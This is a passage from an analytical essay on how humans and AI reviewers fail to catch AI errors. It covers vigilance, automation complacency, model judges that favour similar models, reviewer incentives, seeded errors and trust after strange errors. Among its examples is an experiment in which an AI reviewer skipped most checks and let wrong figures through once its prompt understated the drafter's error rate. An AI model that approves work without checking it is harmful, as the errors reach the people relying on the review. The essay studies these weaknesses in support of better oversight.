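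So the figures are evidence only of what can happen when the rater cannot check the answer. A firm could have the same problem without any faulty code if its clients rate summaries without opening the contracts, because they would give high ratings to summaries that sound right.

### Models as reviewers

A firm without enough lawyers may use a second model to check the first. The same formula applies, and the second model's chance of missing an error now depends on how similar the two models are.

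Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a metric called CAPA. It extends kappa by comparing the answers themselves and the probability that each model gives to every option. For a single multiple-choice question, agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities:

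agreement on one question = sum over options of p₁(option) × p₂(option)

Averaging this over all the questions gives the observed agreement. For the expected agreement, CAPA assumes that each model gives the right option the same probability on every question, equal to that model's average, and divides the rest equally among the wrong options. If two models give the right option a probability of 0.8 on average, and every question has four options, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) / 3, or about 0.653. An observed agreement of 0.75 would then give a CAPA of (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. Using probabilities avoids treating two nearly undecided models as opposites when one gives an option 51% and the other gives it 49%.

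The researchers then had nine models judge, without an answer key, other models' answers to 8,707 hard exam questions. They measured how similar the models were using a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 per cent of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51 per cent.

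Judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, partly because more accurate models both resemble the judges more and deserve higher scores. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84 before adjusting for accuracy, and was between 0.35 and 0.65 for individual judges afterward. Shared errors would produce the remaining correlation, since a judge that relies on its own knowledge will approve a wrong answer it would have given itself. But the study is correlational, and a judge may also prefer a familiar style.

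Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar errors. They sorted 130 openly available models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets, and only slightly with question difficulty. Faulty answer keys could account for some of the trend. Two models that both give the right answer to a question with a wrong key count as sharing an error, and such questions make up more of the apparent errors as models improve.

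Fewer errors can get past review even as models' errors become more similar. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, assumes that progress removes errors peculiar to one model faster than shared ones. Suppose a model makes errors in 10 per cent of its contract summaries and the reviewing model misses half of them, so that 5 summaries in 100 go out wrong. If their successors bring the error rate down to 4 per cent but the reviewer misses three quarters of the remaining errors, 3 in 100 go out wrong. The error rate has fallen by 60 per cent but the errors that pass have fallen by only 40 per cent, so a firm that looked only at the error rate would overestimate its progress.

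Newer studies confirm that different models share errors, although they do not retest the trend with capability. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks to find a way to predict which pairs would fail together. For each pair, they took answers to the same open-ended prompts and measured how much better the texts compressed together than separately, after allowing for how often each character appeared. Texts that repeat the same sequences compress well together.

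Pairs whose writing differed more by this measure were less likely to give the same wrong answers on the benchmarks. The excess of shared wrong answers over chance averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different, so even the most different pairs did not make errors independently. Differences in the meaning of the answers showed no such pattern. The link between writing and shared errors was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for meaning and capability, but its direction was the same on all ten benchmarks. Tieman and Markou adjusted for capability to isolate the effect of the writing, so their study can't show whether stronger models still converge.

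In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The human range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough. Forecast errors also tend to be correlated even when forecasters share no flaw, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong.

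Using several models as reviewers helps somewhat. *Three Ceilings* cites Pombal and colleagues (2026), who found that judges favour their own outputs even when they mark against objective criteria, and that combining judges reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. It also cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues (2026), which found that judges were more likely to approve too much when their behaviour depended more closely on the behaviour of the model they were judging.

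A model reviewer can also share human reviewers' weaknesses. When Park and colleagues gave models the flawed reasoning from their study, the models caught contradictions and made-up details with high accuracy but, like people, were much less reliable on omissions. So a paralegal and a model may catch fewer errors together than their separate results suggest. In the invented case above, the paralegals missed 50 of the human-like model's 100 errors. Suppose the firm adds a model reviewer that also misses half of all the errors. If its misses are unrelated to theirs, 25 errors get past both, but if it misses 80 per cent of the ones they missed, 40 do. The firm can measure this overlap by keeping a file of errors that its paralegals have missed and testing the model reviewer on them.

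## Keeping reviewers attentive when a system is usually right

Reviewers can become more likely to miss errors after seeing a model get many answers right. A paralegal checking a model's first ten contract summaries will probably compare each one with its contract, but may only skim after four hundred correct summaries. The paralegal may have lost focus during a long session, learned from the model's good record to watch it less, or decided that checking is no longer worth the effort. These causes need different remedies. A break helps a tired paralegal, for example, but won't help if the paralegal has decided that checking isn't worthwhile.

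### Attention during a long session

Psychologists call the decline in detection over a long watch the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s for the Royal Air Force, which suspected that its observers were affected. In his Clock Test, subjects watched a simulated radar display for two hours and reported occasional signals. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly.

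In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate industrial processes because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person in the control room to watch the automation for rare faults, which people do badly.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A contract summary also stays on the page, so a paralegal whose mind wanders for two seconds can reread the clause, but a radar operator would have lost the signal. Mackworth's figures therefore do not apply directly to document review, though a tired paralegal may be less inclined to reread.

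### Complacency learned from a steady record

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that automation complacency, or reduced monitoring of a system that is usually right, affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. When the routine missed a malfunction, the participants had to notice and correct it themselves.

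An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes what appears to be one of the two experiments. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For half of the 24 participants, the routine caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9.

Both groups started at a similar level. The group with the alternating routine was soon catching more than 80 per cent of the failures, while the group with the constant routine stayed well below that. The routine failed equally often in the two groups on average, so the number of failures cannot explain the difference. It also made no difference whether the constant routine caught 14 or 9. Within this range, people became complacent because the routine's performance was constant, even when it was poor. Parasuraman and colleagues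 had predicted this on the theory that people form a settled view of an unchanging device early on. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up.

Complacency also depended on having something else to do. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whatever the pattern of reliability. A paralegal who checks summaries between telephone calls is therefore at more risk of complacency than one who does nothing else for an hour, although the performance of Mackworth's subjects declined even when they had nothing to do but watch. The most reliable routine in Parasuraman's experiments still missed one malfunction in eight, far more than a good contract model would. The researchers could only suggest that the effect persists at 99 per cent reliability.

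### Omission and commission

Complacency concerns how closely people watch a system. People show automation bias when they follow an automated recommendation, or fail to act without one, despite available evidence to the contrary. Following a wrong recommendation is an error of commission, and failing to act because the system raised no alarm is an error of omission.

Suppose the contract model also flags risky clauses. The paralegal makes an error of commission by striking out a harmless clause that the model flagged as void, and an error of omission by approving a contract with a ruinous termination clause that the model failed to flag. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine made an error of commission by shutting it off, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the power to idle.

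In their 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that attention plays a central part in both complacency and automation bias. Both affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training, instructions and teamwork do not prevent automation bias. A firm therefore cannot assume that its senior lawyers will avoid these errors, or that requiring a second signature will prevent them.

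### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 per cent quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. Untrained searchers can miss 40 per cent or more of targets when at most one case in ten contains one, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

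The effect also occurs in clinical practice. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal work, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were positive. They missed a much smaller share of the cancers than the service had in its daily work.

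People may miss rare targets partly out of habit, because someone who answers "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row starts to answer too quickly. Inattention is also part of the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. As their title indicates, they attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering.

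As a model improves, reviewers can miss a larger share of its errors and still let fewer through in total. In the baggage task, targets became fifty times rarer and the miss rate rose fourfold, so the number of missed targets fell by 92 per cent. For a contract model, the number of errors reaching clients would rise only if the miss rate grew by a larger factor than the error rate fell, which can happen when reviewers stop checking altogether.

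### When checking stops paying

A reviewer can be fully awake, know exactly how reliable the model is, and still decide not to check. Suppose a check costs $2 of the reviewer's time and catches 80 per cent of errors, and an error that reaches a client costs $100. Checking pays when

error rate × 0.80 × $100 > $2

or whenever the model gets more than 2.5 per cent of its summaries wrong.

| Model's error rate | Does checking pay? | Summaries that go out wrong | Average cost per summary |
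|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | 1.0% | $3.00 |
| 3% | Yes | 0.6% | $2.60 |
| 2% | No | 2.0% | $2.00 |
| 1% | No | 1.0% | $1.00 |

When the model's error rate falls from 3 to 2 per cent, the reviewer stops checking, and clients receive more than three times as many wrong summaries. The reviewer is not making a mistake, because costs keep falling as the model improves. The firm saves on review, but clients receive as many wrong summaries at an error rate of 1 per cent as they did at 5 per cent, when the reviewer was still checking. They receive fewer than that only once the rate drops below 1 per cent.

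This assumes that a check is all or nothing. In Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, the reviewer chooses how long to look. The chance of finding an error that is present after V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If repairing a found error takes R minutes and dealing with a missed one takes c minutes, checking stops paying at an error rate of

q† = κ / (c − R)

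Above that rate, the best amount of time to spend is κ × ln(q/q†), where q is the model's error rate. A reviewer who follows this rule always leaves a share q† of outputs wrong.

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. The threshold is then about 0.85 per cent. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each output if the model errs 10 per cent of the time, and less than a minute if it errs 1 per cent of the time. In both cases 0.85 per cent of outputs go out wrong. In the $2 example, 1 per cent go out wrong at both error rates partly because of the numbers chosen, but in Lijo's model the share is the same at every error rate for which checking is worthwhile. This result depends on the assumed search curve, and with other curves that share changes as the model improves.

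Lijo also calculates how much time a reviewer loses by trusting a model too much. A reviewer who believes the model errs a tenth as often as it really does saves about 12 minutes of review time per output, but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra missed errors are corrected. A reviewer who believes it errs ten times as often as it really does loses only seven minutes. These figures apply when both reviewers would still do some checking.

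Lijo's reviewer bears the whole cost of a missed error, whereas a paralegal usually bears a small part of it. If a missed error costs the firm $100 but the paralegal only $20 in embarrassment and rework, checking is worthwhile for the paralegal only above an error rate of 12.5 per cent. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the paralegal skips a check that the firm wants done.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's model of this conflict. As errors become rarer, the firm has to pay more to keep people checking. It may reasonably delay adopting a better AI, accept occasional failures without review, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The firm loses checking that it wanted, unlike in Lijo's model, where less checking is the right outcome for everybody. A firm can tell which situation it is in by asking whether it would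 still want the check if it did the checking itself.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. If a firm pays reviewers a fixed amount for each correct output, the expected pay needed to sustain any given level of effort is at least

C / p

where p is the model's error rate and C depends on the effort the firm wants. Suppose giving a summary full attention costs a paralegal 50 cents' worth of effort, half the attention costs a quarter of that, and the share of errors caught equals the share of full attention given. To make it worthwhile to catch 80 per cent of errors, the firm must pay $8 per correct summary if the model errs 10 per cent of the time, and $80 if it errs 1 per cent of the time. More elaborate schemes can slow the increase, but as long as pay depends only on accuracy, it still grows without limit.

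The theorem assumes that pay cannot fall below zero. A firm that could fine reviewers heavily for each missed error would not need such rewards. The fear of losing a job or a professional licence may work somewhat like a fine, so the result is more worrying for data labellers paid by the item than for salaried lawyers.

### People checking AI output

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), the largest recent experiment on experts reviewing AI output, tests whether they defer to it. The researchers gave 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise each, with a list showing which of its five answers were right and which were wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was always wrong by three points, either too harsh for work that deserved 8 or too lenient for work that deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague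 had given the grade and others that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own grades. The table shows the average distance between their grades and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| | Grade from a colleague | Grade from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the proposed grade was harsh, teachers corrected it less if it came from the AI than if it came from a colleague. The difference was 22 per cent after Goulas and colleagues adjusted for the teachers' characteristics, and 14 per cent in the unadjusted averages. When the proposed grade was lenient, the difference could easily be due to chance. Who the grade was attributed to mattered less than whether teachers saw a proposed grade at all, since they fell well short of fully correcting even a colleague's grade.

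The teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's, so admiration for it does not explain why they deferred. The gap was smaller when the AI was harsh, and Goulas and colleagues suggest that people take harshness as a sign of competence. The effect appeared among younger, better-educated and more technologically confident teachers, but the comparisons between groups are uncertain. Because the list made the fair grade easy to work out, the experiment is good evidence of automation bias. It can't show complacency, because each teacher saw only one proposed grade.

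Lijo re-analyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants received a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. They were right 84.5 per cent of the time and took about 38 minutes without the model, compared with 70.6 per cent and about 31 minutes with it. Over-trust could explain why they were faster and more often wrong with the model, but people with little at stake in an experiment also have good reason to check little. Lijo notes that the published data are not enough to separate the two explanations.

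AI assistance can slow people down. In a clinical study by Goh and colleagues, physicians with AI help spent about two minutes longer on each case and scored 6.5 per cent higher on reasoning.

A firm that uses a model as a reviewer can make it too trusting with one sentence in the prompt. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check 40 financial briefs, 30 per cent of which contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked the figures and no errors passed. When the prompt gave the rate as 3 per cent, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5 per cent of the briefs. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so it missed errors only where it hadn't looked up such a line. The prompt had stated the cost of each check and of each missed error, and the reviewer mostly followed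 that arithmetic. The experiment provides little evidence about people, but a firm that writes "this model is 99 per cent accurate" into its reviewing prompt may be causing the reviewer to skip its checks.

### What likeness might change

Nearly all of this research varies how reliable a system is, how rare its errors are, or who supposedly produced the output, but not whether the errors resemble human ones. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did vary that, but each person saw only 50 cases from aids that were often wrong, which is too few cases and too many errors for complacency to develop. We therefore don't know whether reviewers relax more with a model that makes human-like errors than with an equally reliable one that doesn't.

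People can become complacent about a system that does not resemble a human, as they did with an automated routine that monitored gauges. This suggests that a firm that chose a model whose errors were unlike human ones would still face complacency among its reviewers, as long as the model was consistently right, although an odd error may make a reviewer more alert than a familiar one would.

Likeness could make matters worse by hiding errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 summaries with 100 errors, reviewers who read everything found 50 of the human-like model's errors and 80 of the alien model's. The human-like model would seem to them to be right 95 per cent of the time and the alien one 92 per cent, although both are right 90 per cent of the time. If reviewers adjust their effort to what they have seen, they will relax more with the human-like model. In Lijo's model, reviewers who believe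 the error rate is half its true value, as they would with the human-like model, let through twice as many errors as reviewers who know the rate. The increase is a quarter if they believe it is four-fifths of the true value, as they would with the alien model.

Human-like failures could also help keep reviewers attentive. In Bastani and Cachon's model, a firm does better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people know when to pay attention and the firm has less attention to pay for. In the same example, a paralegal reviewing the human-like model's summaries of hard contracts would find an error in about one of every four, which is often enough to stay alert. Only 3 per cent of the summaries of easy contracts were wrong, so rare errors would still be a problem there, and the firm would have to know which kind of model it had. I think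 the effect of hidden errors is better supported than this benefit, because it requires only that a reviewer judge the model by the errors that turn up.

### Breaks and changes of task

Shorter shifts counter the decline in reviewers' attention over time. Mackworth found that an interruption, such as a telephone call, could restore his subjects' performance for a while. Rotating reviewers every half hour or so should help for the same reason, although a fresh reviewer who has learned to trust the model is still complacent.

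Firms can also rotate people between doing the work and supervising it. In another experiment from the 1992 report, people alternated every ten minutes between running three flight tasks by hand and having one of them automated. They performed no worse when they took a task back, but while supervising, they noticed only a quarter to a half of the automation's small deviations. Each group had only six people, and nobody supervised continuously, so the experiment can't show whether alternating improved supervision.

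Alternating reliability greatly reduced complacency, but making a system worse is a bad way to keep people alert. With the routine that handled 9 of 16 malfunctions, a person who catches 80 per cent of its failures still leaves about 9 per cent of all malfunctions uncorrected. With the routine that handled 14 of 16, a person has to catch only 30 per cent of the failures to do as well. A firm would do better to vary the mix of contracts so that reviewers alternate between batches with many errors and batches with few.

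### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known error placed among real outputs to measure whether reviewers catch it. Evans and colleagues inserted mammograms for this purpose. If a firm seeds 50 errors and a paralegal catches 35, the estimated catch rate is 70 per cent, give or take about 13 percentage points. The firm must record where it put the errors and remove any the paralegal misses.

The seeded errors have to resemble the real ones. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89 per cent of the seeded errors that replaced one company's figure with another's, because the swap left an obvious duplicate in the brief. It caught only 44 to 67 per cent of the other kinds. A firm that seeded only invented guarantors would overestimate how well its paralegals catch a missing "not". Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the model made and someone corrected, though this requires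 a stock of them.

Seeding has a weaker record as a way of keeping people alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people find rare targets, including making them answer more slowly, having them work in pairs, and adding other targets that appeared often. The only change that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases made screening no more sensitive than having two people screen each image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes people's tendency to miss rare targets as hard to reduce.

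False alarms matter less for contracts than for cancer screening, where each one means a frightened patient and further tests. Suppose the paralegal reviews 1,000 summaries, 10 of which contain errors. A burst of practice raises the catch rate from 60 to 80 per cent, but also leads the paralegal to query 30 more correct summaries. At the earlier prices, catching two more errors saves the firm $200, and the extra checks cost $60.

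Seeded errors can also restore a reviewer's incentive to check. In Yin and colleagues' scheme, the firm pays a bonus only for catching a seeded error, so the reward for effort depends on how many errors the firm seeds, not on how many the model makes. For the paralegal with the 50-cent effort cost, seeding errors in 5 per cent of summaries and paying $16 for each one caught is enough to make it worthwhile to catch 80 per cent of errors. The firm pays an average of 64 cents per summary in bonuses, whether the model errs 10 per cent of the time or 0.1 per cent. This works only if the paralegal cannot tell which errors the firm planted. Yin and colleagues prove that a rational reviewer would respond this way, but did not test the scheme on people.

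### Rewards and warnings

Experiments on rewards partly support paying for detection. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same. When reward and rarity conflicted, rarity had the stronger effect. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses that varied with the situation to encourage people to think before accepting an AI's advice. The bonuses improved how well people and AI performed together, but they also increased mental load, so people completed fewer tasks. They could also make people reject the AI's advice even when it was clearly better. A firm that pays for detection should therefore also count how many correct summaries its paralegals change.

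Warnings are easy to give, and they help a little. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked participants to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a picture contained more dark or light cells. An AI helped with 60 pictures and made systematic mistakes that were easy to see. In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time, others read that it was right 80 per cent of the time, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. Students who were told how often the AI was wrong were less likely to follow its wrong advice than those told how often it was right, although both descriptions gave the same information.

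A general warning about AI mistakes also helped in a second experiment. In a third, the warning gave some protection, but people who received AI support still made more errors than people who did the task alone. The warnings reduced automation bias without removing it, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions don't prevent it. A similar instruction did little for Lijo's AI reviewer. When the prompt added that claims about the drafter's record were unverified, the reviewer noted the point in many of its reviews and then checked nothing, and errors still passed in 17.5 per cent of briefs.

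Vicente and Matute also measured whether people kept making the AI's mistakes on 25 further pictures without its help. Their earlier work had found that people do, and the warnings reduced this effect. If the same happens with contracts, a paralegal who works with one model for months may start making its errors, including ones people don't normally make. The paralegal could then miss those errors in the model's work even when fully attentive.

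### Judging before seeing the answer

Reviewers who write down their own answer before they see the model's have to read the contract, however reliable the model has been, but they can still defer to the model afterwards. Everyone in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiments answered first, and when a human-like aid gave wrong advice to people who had answered correctly, they switched to its answer 34 per cent of the time. No group saw the advice before answering, so it is unclear how much answering first helped.

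The main drawback is that a paralegal who writes a full summary before reading the model's saves no time. The firm could instead ask the paralegal to write answers beforehand to only the two or three questions that matter most, such as who bears the loss and when the right to claim ends. A second person could then review any disagreement with the model's summary before the paralegal can change an answer.

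## Strange errors as warnings, and the effect of removing them

A reviewer who has been skimming summaries for months may start reading the contracts again after finding an invented guarantor. This possibility is the basis of an argument against making models fail more like people:

1. An alien failure is evidence that the model works differently from a person.
2. Overseers notice it and check the model's other work more closely.
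3. A developer who trains the model to fail in familiar ways removes such failures.
4. The underlying difference may survive the training, so the overseers lose the warning but still face the risk.

Schneier and Sanders proposed training of this kind, with heavier penalties for mistakes that people find unintelligible. Dreyfuss and Raux similarly suggest that the people who rank a model's outputs during training could consider how reasonable its mistakes look to a human. They want to bring users' expectations closer to what a model can do, which is sensible if the training also changes how the model works.

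### Whether people notice

People react to how strange an error is, even when it is no more harmful than a familiar one. Dreyfuss and Raux showed this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey first summarised books and articles on parenting into a set of questions and answers, which people then checked. When a parent asks something, Dewey finds the prepared question with the most similar text and displays its answer. Its mistakes are therefore good answers to the wrong question. When asked which brand of car seat to buy, it once explained where in the car to install the seat, and another time it discussed brands of baby food.

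Both replies are useless to someone choosing a car seat, but a person who misunderstood the question might conceivably give the first. The researchers had parents rate real exchanges for usefulness and, separately, for how likely a reasonable human would be to make the same mistake. They then picked five pairs of failures that were equally useless but differed in how reasonable they were. In the main experiment, 905 current or expectant parents read three exchanges in which Dewey had answered well, followed by two failures, either both reasonable or both unreasonable.

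| | After reasonable errors | After unreasonable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Trust fell 75 per cent more after the unreasonable errors than after the reasonable ones. The figures on later use come from only about 15 and 6 people, so the choice of link is better evidence.

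A railway experiment found a similar penalty. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed 33 people sequences of images taken near railway tracks, with red highlights on everyone an AI had supposedly detected. Müller had placed the highlights by hand. Participants gave the AI an average of 95 points out of 100 when it found everybody, 66 when it missed someone who was hard to see, and 54 when it missed someone in plain view. The implausible miss therefore lowered the rating by about 12 points more than the plausible one.

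The implausible misses also lowered participants' overall ratings disproportionately. Participants rated each image and the whole sequence. They rated the sequence 15 points below the average of its images when the misses were implausible, compared with 8 points when the misses were plausible.

The extra 12 points may partly reflect danger, as Müller acknowledges. Someone who is hard to see is often far away, so the train may still have time to brake. Müller had told participants that the AI could not judge danger, but the missed person's position still affected the ratings more than anything else. Plausible misses scored 82 when the person was far off and clear of the tracks, and 36 when the person was on the tracks just ahead of the train. Implausible misses in that most dangerous position scored 45, reversing the usual order. Similarly, a lawyer who discovers the missing "not" might be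 more alarmed by it than by the guarantor, because the client could lose the claim over it.

Another confound is that the simulated AI often lost sight of people it had already found, which would seem odd however visible they were.

In an older experiment that Müller cites, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) gave people an imperfect aid for detecting targets and had them decide whether to accept its judgement. People whose aid had failed on easy cases disagreed with it more on difficult ones, and performed worse overall, than people whose aid had failed only on difficult cases. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of how the brain responds to errors by automated agents, suggests that failures on easy tasks stand out because they don't match what people expect of the system. Pilots can be startled for the same reason when an autopilot does something that doesn't fit their understanding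 of it.

### Strange errors that follow a clear pattern

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected errors on easy tasks to reduce people's reliance on an AI tool more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference. They had 577 American adults watch the tool attempt ten diagrams, which ranged from a chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

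The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

This is weak evidence that strangeness doesn't matter, because the bids were not very sensitive. A fall in the success rate from 90 to 50 per cent makes a chance at 50 cents worth 20 cents less, but it lowered the bids by only 6 cents. The margin of error also includes a 3-cent difference between easy and hard errors, which is as much as two additional errors lowered the bids. On a questionnaire, people who had seen easy errors lowered their expectations of AI slightly more than people who had seen hard ones. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

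Anthis and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing alignment from clarity. Alignment is how well a tool's successes and failures match what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can and can't do. A tool doesn't need to be human-like to have either. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and incapable of conversation, but people expect both and rely on it without hesitation.

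Users can still recognize the limits of a tool that fails in unexpected ways if its failures follow an obvious pattern or they have enough experience with it. In the experiment, the tool oddly failed on the simplest diagrams, but participants could easily spot the pattern because they saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty. Anthis and colleagues expect errors without a visible pattern to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks do, but they have not yet tested this.

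Their account is compatible with the Dewey result, since two baffling replies don't tell a parent which questions Dewey will misunderstand next. It also suggests that reviewers would become less alarmed once they had learned where a model fails. That would be harmless if they kept checking its work there. The experiment can't show whether people would, because the published averages combine bids on easy and hard diagrams. Participants may have bid less on the kind of diagram the tool had got wrong and more on the kind it had got right, which is how an overseer should respond.

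### From lower trust to closer checking

The argument depends on overseers checking more, but most of these experiments measured trust, ratings or use. A parent who loses faith in Dewey can read an article instead. A paralegal whose job is to check the contract model has to keep checking it, so distrust is more likely to make them read more closely.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey provide some support for this. Their participants supervised a process using an aid that diagnosed faults, and different groups worked with it for different lengths of time before it failed. A failure affected trust, complacency and automation bias more strongly than correct recommendations did. One wrong diagnosis could therefore undo some of the complacency that correct ones had produced.

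The study did not compare strange failures with familiar ones, and any error might have the same effect once somebody notices it. Even then, strange failures would give more warnings if reviewers find more of them, as they did in the earlier example of 1,000 summaries.

How strongly people react also depends on when an error occurs. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images each, with at most one false alarm by the classifier. They conclude that trust depends on the timing and severity of errors as well as on the classifier's accuracy. They warn that a designer could exploit this by ending a sequence on a success. In the Dewey experiment, the failures came immediately before the choice of link, which may have made the effect of strangeness larger than it would be in ordinary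 use.

People may react less strongly to a strange error when the model has a human manner. De Visser and colleagues (2016), whom Dreyfuss and Raux cite, concluded that human-like features make trust in an automated agent more resilient. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human’s trustworthiness* cites evidence that, when expectations are high, trust falls more steeply after a failure by automation than after a human error. These findings concern how an agent appears or whether it is human, not which mistakes it makes. But they suggest that a chatty, personable model could make strange errors less effective as warnings, even if nobody had trained the model to avoid them.

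People may also explain the same mistake differently depending on who they think made it. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of computer science students and their tutors, one student attributed an AI's grading mistake to its limited memory, and another attributed a grading mistake to ordinary human fallibility. These are only two remarks, and the study found little evidence that the tutor's supposed identity changed how students judged the feedback. But an overseer who blamed limited memory would have a reason to check long documents, whereas blaming ordinary fallibility would not suggest any particular place to look.

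### What a strange error can reveal

Strange errors are most useful when they reveal a cause that also produces errors nobody would notice. The baby-food reply is harmless because no parent will act on it, but it suggests that Dewey matches wording without understanding the question. Dewey could then also answer a question about a newborn with advice for a one-year-old, which a tired parent might follow. A parent who had seen only sensible misunderstandings would have less reason to worry about that kind of error.

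Strange errors have taught researchers about other models too. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed an MBA course in operations management but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". The usual explanation is that language models receive text in chunks instead of letters, so they may also be unreliable at spelling and anagrams. In image recognition, convolutional networks' good results on ordinary photographs hid their reliance on texture. Researchers discovered it from the networks' mistakes on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture.

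Two of the 2026 studies described earlier provide more recent cases. The models that used ordinary physics in an invented world had apparently fallen back on a familiar exercise, and some wrong answers to LeGris and colleagues' grid puzzles showed that the solver had settled on an unintended rule. People make both kinds of error, so an error can reveal a misread task without being one that only a machine would make.

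A strange error may also have a trivial cause, such as a bad scan. How much it should change an overseer's mind depends on how much more often it occurs in a model with a hidden flaw than in one without. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the contract model partly fills in its summaries from standard leases instead of reading each lease properly. A model with this flaw invents a party in 1 summary in 100, and a model without it does so in 1 in 1,000. One summary with an invented party should raise the lawyer's estimate from 20 to 71 per cent. If the lawyer instead sees 100 summaries without an invented party, the estimate should fall from 20 to 9 per cent.

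Now suppose the developer trains the model to stop inventing parties, so that the rate is 1 in 1,000 whether or not it still relies on standard leases. A hundred clean summaries then provide no evidence about the flaw, and the estimate should stay at 20 per cent. A lawyer who doesn't know about the training will still take the absence of strange errors as evidence and lower the estimate to 9 per cent, and so will be falsely reassured.

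### Rejecting a system that is usually right

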